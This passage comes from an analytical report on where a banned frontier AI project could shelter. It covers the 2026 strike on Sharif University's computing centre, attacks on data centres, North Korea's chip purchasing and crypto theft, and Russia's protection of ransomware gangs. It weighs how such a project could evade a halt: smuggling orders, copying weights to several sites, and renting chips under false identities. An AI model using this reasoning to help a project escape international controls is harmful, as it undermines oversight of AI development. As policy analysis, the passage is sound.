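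Power plants are also targets. Al Jazeera's *Top university says US-Israel attack targeted Iran’s progress, AI learning* reports that Donald Trump threatened in April 2026 to bomb Iran's main ones. Training would stop if an attacker destroyed the plant or substation that supplied a cluster, even if no bomb fell near the chips.

### Engineers who study at Sharif and leave

Iran produces good engineers but has trouble keeping them. The highest scorers on its national university entrance examination fill places at Sharif and the University of Tehran first, according to a Hoover Institution paper written with Texas A&M University. The paper also describes pressures that lead many students to think about emigrating. Sharif graduates who had left Iran once took first place, third place and several more of the top ten in a doctoral examination at Stanford, according to Asadollah Kalantarian, a Sharif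 lecturer who cited the result in praise of the university.

Official assessments of Iranian research conflict. Iran ranks 15th for the number of AI publications in one index, and Afshin said in 2025 that it had risen from 33rd to 30th in the Nature index, which counts papers in leading scientific journals. But Hossein Asadi, Sharif's representative on the platform, said at the unveiling that Iran compared badly with its neighbours in AI, citing a decline in research articles and slow growth in AI companies. His remark is more credible because he made it at a ceremony meant to celebrate progress.

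There is little sign that anyone in Iran has trained a very large model. Alireza Karami, who works on industrial uses of AI, told The National that Iranian models were impressive but small and that relying on smuggled chips slowed the work and made it less reliable. A team that relocated to Iran would have to bring more of its own experience in running big clusters than one that moved to Russia, where Sber's engineers could help.

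Researchers who moved to Tehran to work on a banned technology might also fear assassination. Israel has killed Iranian nuclear scientists, and Kalantarian told the Iranian news agency ILNA, in *سامانههای جایگزین در دانشگاه شریف فعال شد*, that Iran's enemies had a record of assassinating its scientists.

### The strike of 6 April 2026

The United States and Israel began their joint offensive on 28 February 2026, and its opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A strike hit Sharif University's information and communications technology centre at about 2:30 a.m. on 6 April, near the end of what Iranians call the 40-day war. No casualties were reported.

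In an open letter from Sharif University of Technology (2026), Tajrishi wrote that the attack had destroyed digital infrastructure, servers and research data gathered over decades. Asadi, who runs Sharif's high-performance computing centre and the national AI infrastructure project, said all the equipment was gone. Mehr News Agency's *خدمات پردازش سریع و خدمات پایه هوش مصنوعی دانشگاه شریف متوقف شد* reports that 8,000 users lost access to computing. A Sharif service that Asadi called Iran's equivalent of ChatGPT also stopped. It had been available for a few months, without advertising, to universities, industrial companies and large organisations.

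The centre did much more than AI. In a television interview about a month later, Tajrishi said that about 1,500 companies used it and that nearly 760 technology firms near the university kept their servers there, according to Mehr News Agency's *ناگفتههایی از تخریب مرکز فناوری اطلاعات دانشگاه شریف در جنگ رمضان*. News' *US, Israeli jets bomb artificial intelligence infrastructure in Iranian capital* (2026) cites Fars, an Iranian news agency, for the claim that the centre supported the national AI platform. Asadi was in a position to know, and his account agrees, but both he and Fars are on the Iranian side.

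Foreign journalists confirmed the damage. An Associated Press team visited the site that day, and Mohammed Vesal, an economics professor, told the team that all the university's web services were down, according to Arab Times' *Airstrike Hits Tehran’s Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems* (2026). Nobody outside Iran seems to have checked how many AI chips were in the building, whether they included the ones Afshin's office had bought, or whether the platform had machines elsewhere.

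The university's estimate of the damage gives a rough upper limit on the number of chips. Tajrishi put the damage at about 10 trillion tomans, which is about $120 million at the 2025 exchange rate that bne IntelliNews used, and less now because the rial has since fallen. If the whole sum were for replacing AI servers, it would cover about 1,200 H100s at Iranian prices. But it also included a building, ordinary servers and several other departments, so the centre probably held far fewer.

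Iranian accounts of the data loss differ. Kalantarian said the university had made backups, and that emails and important information on the servers had survived. In a notice carried in Mehr News Agency's *اطلاعیه مهم مرکز پردازش سریع دانشگاه شریف*, the computing centre confirmed that it had copies of its service software, websites and customer accounts. It did not mention users' research files, so Tajrishi may have been right about those. The centre still could not restart until it had a working network and replacement hardware.

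### Why the attackers chose Sharif

Neither the United States nor Israel claimed the strike. Israel had said in general terms that it would attack military sites inside Iranian universities, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026). The United States, the EU and Britain had already sanctioned Sharif over alleged work with military and nuclear bodies. According to The Boston Globe's *Iranians condemn strike on a top university*, reprinted from The New York Times, a student newsletter at Amirkabir University said the damaged parts of Sharif's campus had housed drone research. Vesal called Sharif a purely academic institution.

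Tajrishi gave two explanations for the strike. The day after, he said that the enemy "did not want us to achieve AI technology" (Briefly, *Top university says US-Israel attack targeted Iran's progress, AI learning*). A month later he told Iranian television that the attackers had chosen the centre in response to Iran's attack on Oracle, an American cloud company. *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (Goldman, 2026) also describes an American attack on an Iranian data centre as a response to Iran's bombing of its neighbours' data centres, but does not name Sharif.

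Retaliation seems the better explanation, partly because the attackers apparently did not hit Amirkabir University. Amirkabir had publicly advertised the most modern AI chips known to be in Iran and claimed 60% of the country's market for high-performance computing. It is not among the four universities in the government's rebuilding plan, so its machines probably survived. An attacker whose main aim was to end Iranian AI research would have had good reason to hit Amirkabir as well as Sharif. This is only indirect evidence, since the chips may have been off campus or the attackers may not have known about them.

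Iran was also nowhere near the frontier, and Sharif was one of more than 30 educational institutions that Iran says were hit in five weeks. The strike therefore cannot count as an attempt to stop frontier AI, and neither government has stated that aim. It is good evidence that bombs can quickly remove a host's computing power, but much weaker evidence that a government at peace would bomb a host to enforce a halt. Using force as a treaty's last resort would be a separate decision, and a far more dangerous one if the host had nuclear weapons.

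### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres

In the first week of March 2026, a month before the strike on Sharif, Iranian drones or missiles hit three Amazon data centres, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The damage took them offline and disrupted banks, payment systems and delivery apps across the region. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that these were believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any conflict.

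Fars said that Iran chose the Bahrain site because such centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. The US military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's model Claude, but it is not known whether the strikes affected any of it. The Revolutionary Guards, the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces, published a list of 29 technology targets in the region, including sites belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir.

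On 21 July Iran struck Amazon's Bahrain site again. According to Goldman, Iran and the United States had between them attacked at least five data centres by August. He dates the first attack on the Bahrain site to 30 April, which cannot be right if Kahn was already describing one on 9 March. Goldman may have meant the start of the disruption that Amazon's status page was still showing in August.

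These attacks show how hard it is to defend a data centre. The UAE's air defences had shot down hundreds of Iranian drones by 3 March, according to Recorded Future, yet two data centres in the country were hit that week. An attacker can also take a site offline without reaching the servers. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Kahn, pointed out that knocking out some of the chillers is enough.

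Putting a cluster underground would give a host only limited protection. Iran has built nuclear facilities inside mountains, and rock would protect the chips from most bombs. But almost all the electricity a cluster uses turns into heat, so a 70 MW site would need large cooling equipment on the surface, where satellites could find it and drones could destroy it.

The attacks have also affected lawful investment. Some insurers no longer cover data centres, and premiums have risen steeply. The UAE has decided to revise its plans for a giant AI site, according to DonanımHaber's *İran saldırıları, BAE'nin veri merkezi planlarını revize etmesine sebep oldu*. A banned project in Tehran probably could not have bought insurance at all, so the project or its host would bear the whole loss.

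### Rebuilding since the strike

Sharif's supporters began raising money within days. ILNA's *فعالیت صندوق بازسازی و نوسازی دانشگاه شریف آغاز شد* describes a fund for donations from graduates, companies and the public, to which a young entrepreneur had promised several billion tomans. Around the end of May, Afshin announced that the state would rebuild Sharif, three other universities and the Pasteur Institute, a medical research centre. Iran Daily's *War-damaged universities, Pasteur Institute to be rebuilt via tax credits, official says* reports that the government had little cash, so it would pay through tax credits and bring in the banks.

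Tajrishi said that no rebuilding had taken place by mid-October 2026 because nobody had allocated any money. Four banks had agreed to finance the work at the universities over a period of up to 24 months, and he asked for a faster schedule. Officials had told him that the state would pay no more than about 5 trillion tomans, half of Sharif's estimate of its losses. It is unclear whether that sum was for Sharif alone. Mehr News Agency's *حمایت فوری برای بازسازی زیرساخت پردازشی AI؛ قطع ارائه خدمات به ۱۷۰مرکز* also reports that about 170 universities and research centres had lost all the AI computing that Sharif used to provide.

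Tajrishi denied that other centres had filled the gap. He was asking for money, so he had a reason to stress the loss. Amirkabir may also have taken on some of the work. But Sharif was paying 10.5 billion tomans a month to rent a minimal amount of computing power for urgent tasks. That is about $126,000 at the 2025 exchange rate and less now, which is not enough to buy two H100s in Iran.

The university is still working on AI. In late November it opened a centre for using AI to reduce energy waste in industry, according to Press TV's *Sharif University launches energy AI center to boost industrial efficiency* (2026). Such research can run on modest or rented machines, so the opening does not mean that Sharif has replaced its lost hardware.

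Sanctions explain only part of the delay. Sanctions and the fall of the rial both raise the price of replacement chips, but Tajrishi's main complaint was that the government had not paid. A government that had promised to protect a relocated project might find the money sooner than Iran's government has for a university. With $420 million and a supplier as fast as Shreya, a buyer could replace 4,300 H100s in two and a half months, but replacing 54,000 chips at that pace would take years. Even Amazon, which can buy chips legally, had not restored normal service in Bahrain months after the first strike, though it was working under the threat of further attacks.

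A relocated project that prepared for an attack would lose less than Sharif did. It could keep copies of its weights in several places and save its training progress at a distant site every hour. A strike would then destroy chips and delay the work, but the project would still have the model. It could run the model again on about 15 servers, which would fit in an ordinary building. Dividing the chips among several sites would also keep a single attack from destroying them all.

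The danger of an attack still makes sheltering a project less attractive. In the earlier invented example, a country that had already lost most of its trade expected to lose about 3 more units by sheltering a project worth 10. If f is the chance that an attack destroys the hardware before the project produces anything useful, the project's expected value to the host is (1 − f) × 10. Sheltering it is then worthwhile only if f is below about two thirds. The real threshold would be lower, because bombs also damage whatever is nearby. At Sharif, they destroyed a transport research institute, a centre for water and the environment, and the rooms of the philosophy of science group.

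## North Korea's AI research and its purchasing networks

North Korea probably has more money for smuggled AI chips than Iran, because its hackers steal cryptocurrency worth billions of dollars. Yet its researchers' published papers show no sign of a modern AI chip in the country, only graphics cards from 2016 to 2018. The state could afford enough servers to run a finished model. To train a new one, it would need China or Russia to let through the hardware for a large enough cluster, and foreign researchers to agree to live in a country that might not let them leave.

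### What North Korean researchers publish

North Korean programmers have worked on AI since the 1990s, when their Go-playing program won international competitions. *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), by Hyuk Kim for the North Korea website 38 North, surveys the later work. The government set up an AI research institute in 2013, Kim Il Sung University opened a centre for speech and text recognition a year later, and many universities have added AI courses since 2018.

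North Korea publishes very little AI research internationally. For 38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research*, Hyuk Kim searched a database of peer-reviewed literature for about 800 technical terms and found 161 papers with North Korean authors between 2017 and 2023, out of more than 2.5 million worldwide. That ranked the country 145th of 160. China had about 860,000 papers. The count is a poor measure of ability because it leaves out North Korea's own journals and some of the search terms also pick up ordinary statistics. But it does suggest that few North Koreans have much contact with AI research elsewhere.

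The most openly military study he found appeared in one of the domestic journals in 2022. Its two North Korean authors described a battle simulation that used reinforcement learning. They rewarded the program for winning, for the share of its shells that hit the enemy and for how long it survived. Developers of frontier models use the same general method in post-training, but a small simulated battle can run on a single computer.

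The best evidence on hardware comes from the Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), a think tank attached to South Korea's intelligence service. MLex's *North Korea's AI research heightens cyber risks, South Korean institute warns* (2025) summarises the institute's November 2025 report, which describes compact programs for recognising faces, tracking several moving objects, generating speech and analysing accents. The researchers designed these programs for places with little power and data. In June 2026, INSS followed up with a study of papers published between 2023 and 2026. According to ETtoday (2026), a Taiwanese news site, the research in those papers used two Nvidia graphics cards, the Tesla P100 and the GeForce RTX 2070, and a Qualcomm phone chip, the Snapdragon 820.

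### The "RTX 2700" and other old cards

Press reports on the first INSS study named a different card. Patrick's *North Korea weaponizes banned Nvidia GPUs in push to steal more crypto* calls it the RTX 2700, but Nvidia has never sold a card of that name. The later INSS studies give the RTX 2070, so someone probably swapped two digits. The RTX 2070 is a gaming card that cost about $500 when it went on sale in October 2018.

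*INSS "북한 AI '지혜의 샘', 해외모델 개조했을 것"* (박, 2026) summarises a third INSS study, published on 26 November 2026. It adds that a 2022 Kim Il Sung University paper used four Titan XP cards and that a mathematics institute used a single P100 for a 2025 paper. The table compares these cards with the H100, using Nvidia's specifications.

| Card | On sale since | Peak speed, trillion FLOP per second | Memory | Cards needed to equal one H100's speed |
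|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla P100 | 2016 | about 20 | 16 GB | about 50 |
| Titan XP | 2017 | about 12 | 12 GB | about 80 |
| RTX 2070 | 2018 | about 30 | 8 GB | about 33 |
| H100 | 2022 | about 1,000 | 80 GB | 1 |

At 40% utilisation, one RTX 2070 would take more than 50,000 years to perform the calculations in GPT-4's training. The 7-trillion-weight model in the earlier examples would also fill the memory of 875 of these cards, which have no fast link for exchanging data with each other.

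INSS estimates that training a chatbot from scratch on four old graphics cards would take decades. The formula for training time supports this, but only for a small chatbot. In 30 years, four Titan XPs at 40% utilisation would perform about 2 × 10²² FLOP, a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4. That is enough to train a model with 3 billion weights on a trillion tokens.

The cards' age is limited evidence that the sanctions work, because at least one card reached North Korea despite them. UN Resolution 2397 banned the supply of computer parts to the country in December 2017, and the RTX 2070 went on sale ten months later. INSS suspects a supply network centred on China, with shippers and financiers in Southeast Asia.

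Published papers also show only what the state allows its scientists to disclose. A military laboratory with better chips would be unlikely to list them in a foreign journal. On 29 October 2026, South Korea's intelligence service told members of parliament that North Korea had created a new body to direct AI development for defence, according to Financial News (2026), a South Korean business daily. If the state has bought any modern AI servers, that body is more likely than a mathematics institute to have them.

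### The Fountain of Wisdom chatbot

On 17 November 2026, North Korean television showed a chatbot called Fountain of Wisdom, which Kim Il Sung University had built with a trading company. North Korea had not previously revealed the name and screen of such a program. *North Korea shows off 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot* (Morales, 2026) calls it homegrown, but INSS thinks the developers probably adapted an open model from abroad.

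INSS gives two reasons for thinking the chatbot was built on a foreign model. The first is that the university's hardware could not have trained the underlying model in a reasonable time. The second is that the chatbot has two filters. A notice at the top of the screen allows only questions about science and technology, and a separate program passes on only the questions it classes as factual. A foreign model will have learned from South Korean websites, and further training on North Korean texts does not erase that knowledge, so the filters may be there to keep it from users. INSS concedes that the developers could have put the same filters on a model of their own. The hardware is therefore the better argument, provided that the cards described in the papers are the best the university has.

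Choi Hyun-kyu, an expert on North Korean technology at a South Korean state research institute, is more impressed by the country's engineers. 머니투데이's *세계대회 휩쓸었던 PC바둑 개발자도 있다...북한 AI 기술에 '깜짝'* (2026) reports a talk in which he called North Korea a fast follower with few resources. Its researchers import open models and adapt them heavily for industry, farming, medicine and defence. In 2025 a team at Kim Il Sung University published a more efficient training method, based on a study of how ChatGPT and Meta's Llama models work. Choi rated their mathematics highly but said outsiders need to verify North Korea's claims about its systems.

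North Korean hackers have adopted open models too. In August 2026 the South Korean security company Genians said that the hacking group Kimsuky had set up software to run AI models on its own machines and use them to search documents, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korean Hacking Group Builds AI Tools for Cyberattacks, Report Says* (2026).

North Korean engineers know how to compress a model and adapt it to a new task. Those skills would be useful to a relocated project that brought its own weights, especially if it had few chips. But none of the published work involves thousands of chips running together, and North Korea has no counterpart to Sber, so the project would have to bring all the experience needed to work at that scale.

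### Stolen cryptocurrency and the price of H100s

North Korean workers abroad earn enough to buy at most about 16,000 H100s a year at Chinese smugglers' prices. Theft brings in much more. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis estimates that North Korea stole about $1.3 billion in 2024 and $2 billion in 2025. The FBI blamed a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor for stealing $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025.

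On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed the same group, though Donald Trump said, "We don't know if it's North Korea", according to Yeni Şafak's *FBI* (2026). North Korea has long denied such accusations, and its foreign ministry called them "absurd slander" in March, as Financial Express' *What is TraderTraitor?* (2026) reports.

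By late November, the US government and private companies had frozen more than $2.7 billion of the money, and American courts had allowed the Justice Department to seize or restrain over $1.2 billion of that, according to the Associated Press's *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency* (2026). That leaves the thieves with at most $3.6 billion.

The table converts these sums into H100s at the price Russia paid in 2024 and at the Chinese smugglers' price.

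| Source of money | Amount | H100s at $32,500 | H100s at $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bybit theft | $1.5 billion | 46,000 | 30,000 |
| All thefts in 2025 | $2 billion | 62,000 | 40,000 |
| Binance theft, less frozen funds | $3.6 billion | 111,000 | 72,000 |

Ten thousand H100s, slightly more than Shreya sent to Russia, would cost $325 million to $500 million, at most a third of the Bybit theft. A hundred thousand would cost $3.25 billion to $5 billion, so the rest of the Binance money might pay for them, but only at the lower price.

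The state could not spend all of this on chips. Launderers take a share, and the thieves may be unable to convert some of the money. What remains must also fund missiles, nuclear weapons and imports for the leadership. Even so, the state could have afforded 10,000 H100s in either of the last two years.

North Korea had stolen $1.5 billion in one attack, yet a mathematician there was still working on a single nine-year-old graphics card. A lack of money cannot explain this, because better cards cost a few hundred dollars. Perhaps the mathematics institute has low priority, or the few good chips go to the military. Either way, the income from theft has not produced a visible AI programme.

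### Buying banned goods for weapons

North Korea has long experience in buying goods that other countries forbid their companies to sell it. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, examined a North Korean missile that struck the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv in January 2024. It found more than 290 foreign electronic components, mostly from companies based in the United States. Over three quarters of the components with a readable date were from 2021 to 2023, so North Korea had obtained recent Western parts and built them into a missile within a few years at most.

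Missile electronics are easier to buy than AI servers. Many of the parts are cheap and have a wide range of ordinary uses, and a year's supply might fit in a few crates. An AI server costs over $250,000, and manufacturers, banks and governments have become suspicious of large orders from unknown companies.

The servers would not be difficult to transport. Ten thousand H100s come in 1,250 servers, each weighing a little over 100 kilograms, and would fit into a few dozen lorries. The sellers are in the grey market in neighbouring China. At the usual 200 to 300 chips per order, North Korean buyers would need 33 to 50 orders for 10,000 chips, which seems possible for a network that supplies a missile programme. For 100,000 chips they would need at least 330 orders and would be buying about 15% of all the smuggled chips in China, which the Chinese authorities would almost certainly notice.

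North Korea could afford H100s, and China would decide whether to let them through. Chinese law lets dealers sell the chips within China, but selling them to North Korea would violate a UN resolution that China voted for. Beijing has tolerated other violations, including the employment of North Korean workers. It might be less tolerant of one that risked its own access to chips or helped a banned project next to its border.

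Renting computing power would let North Korea use advanced chips without bringing them across its border. Hyuk Kim warned in 2024 that North Korean researchers could use Nvidia's A100s and H100s through foreign cloud services, because sanctions mainly cover physical goods. North Korea already has thousands of IT workers who take remote jobs under false identities. In its last report, the UN expert panel put their earnings at $250 million to $600 million a year. In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed that such workers were using commercial AI services to write code and disguise their identities.

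Workers with false papers and foreign bank accounts could probably rent a few hundred chips. Renting tens of thousands would be far harder, because cloud companies know their largest customers much better. The machines would also be in another country, where North Korea could not protect them from seizure.

A project that only ran its finished model in North Korea would avoid most of these difficulties. The 15 servers needed for a 7-trillion-weight model would cost about $6 million at the Chinese price, and North Korean buyers could get them in a single order. North Korea funds itself partly by hacking, and a model that could find weaknesses in banks' software might pay for itself in one theft. The project may therefore be worth more to North Korea than to Russia or Iran, even if it never trained a new model there.

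### A national supply of 2,900 megawatts

South Korea's statistics office estimates that North Korea has generated about 25 terawatt-hours of electricity a year in recent years, an average of roughly 2,900 MW for 26 million people. The computing hardware alone at the American AI site in New Carlisle needs more than a third of that power. Kim Sang-bae writes in *North Korea's AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence* that the country cannot develop cutting-edge models partly because it lacks sufficient electricity, advanced chips and data.

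He is right about a site like New Carlisle, but 10,000 H100s need only about 17.5 MW of capacity, or 0.6% of the country's average output. The government already decides which factories and districts get power, so it could supply a site of that size by slightly cutting everyone else's supply. A site with 100,000 H100s would need about 175 MW, or 6% of national output, and many factories and homes would lose power.

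A steady supply would be harder to arrange, because much of the electricity comes from hydropower, which falls in winter and in droughts. Diesel generators could fill the gaps, but running 10,000 H100s on diesel all year would burn roughly 180,000 barrels, more than a third of the refined oil that the UN allows North Korea to import annually. Russia has delivered oil far above that limit since 2024, so North Korea would depend on a neighbour for the fuel too.

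### What Russia and China have supplied

Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un signed a treaty in Pyongyang on 19 June 2024. It commits Russia and North Korea to cooperate fully in science and technology, including AI, according to NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI*. In a report cited by Kim Sang-bae, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team found that Russia has supplied North Korea with short-range air defence systems and electronic warfare equipment since November 2024. Kim Sang-bae thinks North Korea has also learned a good deal about drones from the war in Ukraine.

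Nothing in the public record suggests that Russia has sent AI servers, and it has few to spare, since Sber itself is asking for Chinese chips. North Korea does not need Russia to supply models either, since anyone can download GigaChat's weights. Russian expertise could help more, because a few of Sber's engineers could teach a North Korean team a great deal about large training runs. The air defences might also help protect data centres, which have proved easy to bomb in the Middle East.

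UN Security Council Resolution 2321 has restricted such teaching since November 2016. It requires member states to suspend scientific and technical cooperation with people sponsored by the North Korean government. Medical exchanges are exempt. Cooperation in nuclear science, aerospace and advanced manufacturing needs the UN sanctions committee's approval. In other fields, a government may go ahead if it decides that the work will not help North Korea's weapons programmes and notifies the committee first. The resolution does not name AI, so Russia or China could claim that this last exception covers a joint AI project. Other governments would struggle to disprove this because no UN expert panel is left to investigate.

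Scientists in several countries kept working with North Korean researchers after the resolution. Hyuk Kim's study of their joint papers found co-authors from at least 12 countries and 45 institutions between 2017 and 2023. About 70 of the papers had Chinese co-authors, many of them at universities in north-eastern China, near the North Korean border.

Not all of these papers broke the ban. One, from 2017, used a neural network to control the speed of motors in industrial robots, and its authors worked in North Korea, China and the United States. Four of them had published on the same subject in 2016 with funding from the same Chinese grants, so the work may have ended before the resolution. One of the North Koreans had earned his doctorate at Northeastern University in China. Such training may have done more for North Korean AI than any single paper, and customs inspections cannot detect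 it.

### What foreign researchers would risk

Virgil Griffith, an American programmer, worked for the foundation behind the cryptocurrency Ethereum. In April 2019 he travelled through China to Pyongyang to speak at a cryptocurrency conference, although the US State Department had refused him permission. US prosecutors said he had explained how the technology could help North Korea evade sanctions. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, defended him, saying the talk had used only public information.

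The FBI arrested Griffith that November. He pleaded guilty in 2021 to conspiring to violate US sanctions law, and in April 2022 a judge sentenced him to 63 months in prison and a $100,000 fine. Prosecutors also charged a Spaniard and a Briton with conspiring with him, so foreigners risked prosecution too.

If a visit of a few days and some general advice could bring a sentence of more than five years, an AI researcher who took the weights of a frontier model to Pyongyang and worked there for years could expect a far longer one. The staff of a relocated project would already face charges for defying the halt, and some might not care about another charge. But from Moscow they could travel to other countries that refuse extradition, while association with North Korea would rule out most of those countries and make a later pardon at home much less likely.

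North Korea has tried to recruit a foreign weapons team before. In 1992 it hired dozens of missile specialists from Russia's Makeyev design bureau, but Russian security officers stopped them and their families at a Moscow airport. The specialists were willing to go because they had almost no income. Frontier AI researchers are among the best-paid employees in the world, and few of them would choose Pyongyang if they could move to Moscow or change careers.

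The experience of the Pyongyang University of Science and Technology suggests that foreign researchers in North Korea could work for years under close watch, but would risk being taken hostage. Christian donors abroad helped to fund the university, which opened in 2010, and foreign volunteers taught its students in English. The teachers had internet access but could not move freely outside the campus. In 2017 the authorities detained two Korean-Americans who had worked there and held them for about a year. Later in 2017 the United States banned its citizens from travelling to North Korea, and the American teachers had to leave.

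Isolation would slow the research less than it might seem. The state gives its hackers internet access and could do the same for a foreign team. The team could also bring its code and data along with its weights and work offline for months. It would still lack a research group's usual outside contact, such as new recruits, visitors and calls to a supplier's engineers when the network fails.

North Korean colleagues would be a greater problem for the host. To help improve the model, they would have to use it without filters like those on Fountain of Wisdom, and a frontier model can answer questions about South Korea, the Kim family or life abroad. The state would probably choose people it already trusts, as it does for hacking, and keep them apart from the foreigners outside working hours. The project would then have a small local staff under orders to learn as much as possible. Once the local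 staff could run the model themselves, the foreign researchers, who would still need the government's permission to go home, would have little to bargain with.

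## Russian shelter for ransomware groups

Russia already shelters people whom Western governments want to arrest. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and many of the gangs that use it have worked from Russia for years with little trouble from the police. *Take the bribe but watch your back* (Sherman, 2024) cites one count in which hackers linked to Russia took 74% of the world's ransomware revenue in 2021. Russia's treatment of these gangs is some guide to how it would treat a banned AI project. It has left the most useful hackers alone, jailed others when foreign pressure rose, and released Western prisoners to get several hackers back.

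### An unwritten contract

Sherman, a fellow of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes an unspoken contract between the Kremlin and hackers. The hackers should attack mainly foreign targets, avoid undermining Russian foreign policy and respond to state requests. In return, the authorities mostly leave them alone. Some gangs build the first rule into their software. REvil, which extorted hundreds of millions of dollars, changed its malware to avoid computers that use Russian. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025) reports that gangs now also forbid attacks on the BRICS countries, including China and India.

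Russia is much less tolerant of hackers who steal from Russians. In 2012 Russian police arrested eight men who had taken some $4 million from several dozen banks, including a few Russian ones, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2018). Dmitri Alperovitch, a former chief technical officer of the security company CrowdStrike, told Fortune (2021) that the Kremlin sometimes lets arrested hackers choose between prison and working for the state.

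Individual officers sell protection too. In 2016 Grigory Tsaregorodtsev, an officer in the Federal Security Service (FSB), found a group in Perm that sold stolen American card data, and asked for a bribe. The group paid him $1.7 million. In February 2022 the interior ministry, a rival agency, arrested six of the group's members anyway. They informed on Tsaregorodtsev, and in April 2024 a court sentenced him to nine years in prison. His lawyers had argued that he was guilty only of fraud, since he never delivered the protection. Sherman suggests that the FSB may have allowed his prosecution because other hackers would stop paying if an officer could take their money and do nothing.

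### Evidence of state direction

It is harder to show that the Russian state directs the gangs than that it tolerates them. The most specific claims come from Western governments. In 2017 the US Justice Department charged two FSB officers with paying criminal hackers to break into Yahoo and millions of email accounts. In July 2026 Britain and the EU sanctioned 24 people and entities. *EU and UK sanction Russia's entire cyber ecosystem* (Stan, 2026) calls this their first joint package of this kind. The British government said that a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, had worked with cybercriminals to recruit hackers from universities (The Hacker News, *U.S. Sanctions First VPN Service and Malware Cryptor Seller Over Ransomware Support*, 2026). Russia also allegedly used passwords stolen by the criminal program Lumma Stealer for espionage. Western courts can rarely test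 such accusations when the suspects stay in Russia.

Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant* (2021) began a series of studies that sort gangs' ties with the Russian state into direct links, indirect links and tacit agreement. The 2025 study draws on leaked chats from Conti, a large ransomware gang. A member known as Professor gave the GRU a list to review, possibly of past victims, and wrote that his contacts in Russia's foreign intelligence service wanted material on COVID-19. In July 2020 Conti broke into Academi, an American private military contractor, and the Russian government apparently received some of the files. Recorded Future does not know whether anyone ordered the attack.

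Other parts of the study are inference. A hacker may exaggerate his contacts to impress colleagues. The claim that a member of parliament probably protected Conti depends on one researcher's account that the politician shared private flights with its members. Recorded Future also reads a lack of punishment as a sign that the Kremlin tolerates or approves of a gang, but bribed or uninterested police would also leave a gang unpunished. It describes its evidence from arrests and prisoner exchanges as "indicators, not dispositive proof". Overall, the evidence supports the view that the Russian state widely tolerates these gangs and occasionally gives them tasks, but not that it centrally controls them.

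### REvil's arrest and early release

In spring 2021 a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel carrier, set off panic buying on the East Coast. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin set up a joint group of experts on ransomware that June, and Washington began passing information about suspects to Moscow. On 14 January 2022 the FSB announced that it had arrested 14 members of REvil at the United States' request. A senior official said in the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official on Cybersecurity* (2022) that one of those arrested was responsible for the Colonial attack.

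It is unclear what Russia wanted in return for the arrests. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2022) reported that many experts saw them as an attempt to reduce tension over the 100,000 troops Putin had placed near Ukraine. The White House official denied any connection, but threatened "severe costs" for an invasion during the same call. If Moscow wanted goodwill, it lost it by invading about six weeks later. Russia had given up little by making the arrests. Recorded Future argues that Russia acts against hackers when the foreign pressure they attract outweighs their value to the state.

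Cooperation with Washington collapsed after the invasion, but the suspects were not all released at once. Courts sentenced four of them to between four and a half and six years in October 2024, as SecurityWeek reports. Another four received five years in June 2025 and walked free the same day, because the court decided that they had already served enough time awaiting trial. The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025) notes that the case against these four had nothing to do with REvil's ransomware attacks. (Recorded Future describes the REvil sentences as suspended, which does not match the court reports.)

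The four men freed in 2025 had spent almost three and a half years in custody, so Russia's protection had failed them, though it still kept them out of an American prison. Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian member of REvil arrested at the Polish border in 2021, was sentenced to almost 14 years in prison in the United States and ordered to repay $16 million, according to Jones (2025).

Russia kept making arrests without the joint group. In September 2024, American and European authorities seized the systems of Cryptex, a cryptocurrency exchange, and two related services that had allegedly laundered more than a billion dollars. About a week later, Russian investigators announced nearly 100 arrests and the seizure of $16 million. Recorded Future doubts that anyone could prepare such a large case in a week, and concludes that the Russian authorities had probably been watching Cryptex and acted when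 the pressure rose. That November, Russia reportedly arrested Mikhail Matveev, a ransomware figure for whom the United States had offered a $10 million reward, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2024).

Conti's leaders have fared better. In 2025, Germany put four senior figures from Conti and its sister group Trickbot on the EU's most-wanted list, including Vitalii Kovalev, whom it names as Conti's leader. By that autumn, Recorded Future had seen no Russian action against any of the four. It attributes the difference to Conti's usefulness as a source of intelligence, since Cryptex only moved money. That explanation fits the known cases, but better political connections would also explain them.

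### Hackers in prisoner exchanges

Russia's protection of cybercriminals is weakest when they travel abroad. US agents caught Roman Seleznev, who stole and sold payment card data, on holiday in the Maldives in 2014. Swiss police arrested Vladislav Klyushin, who had traded shares on hacked company information, when he landed for a ski trip. On 1 August 2024 both men went home in an exchange of eight Russians for 16 prisoners, as KrebsOnSecurity (2024) reports. Russia has since got back at least two more people accused of cybercrime.

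| Returned to Russia | Case | Position before the exchange | Released by Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Seleznev, August 2024 | Theft and sale of card data | Serving 27 years in the United States | 16 prisoners, for eight Russians |
| Vladislav Klyushin, August 2024 | $93 million from trading on hacked information | Serving nine years in the United States | Same exchange |
| Alexander Vinnik, February 2025 | Laundering billions of dollars in cryptocurrency | In US custody after pleading guilty | Marc Fogel, an American teacher |
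| Daniil Kasatkin, January 2026 | Alleged role in a ransomware gang | In French custody, with extradition to the United States ordered | Laurent Vinatier, a French researcher |

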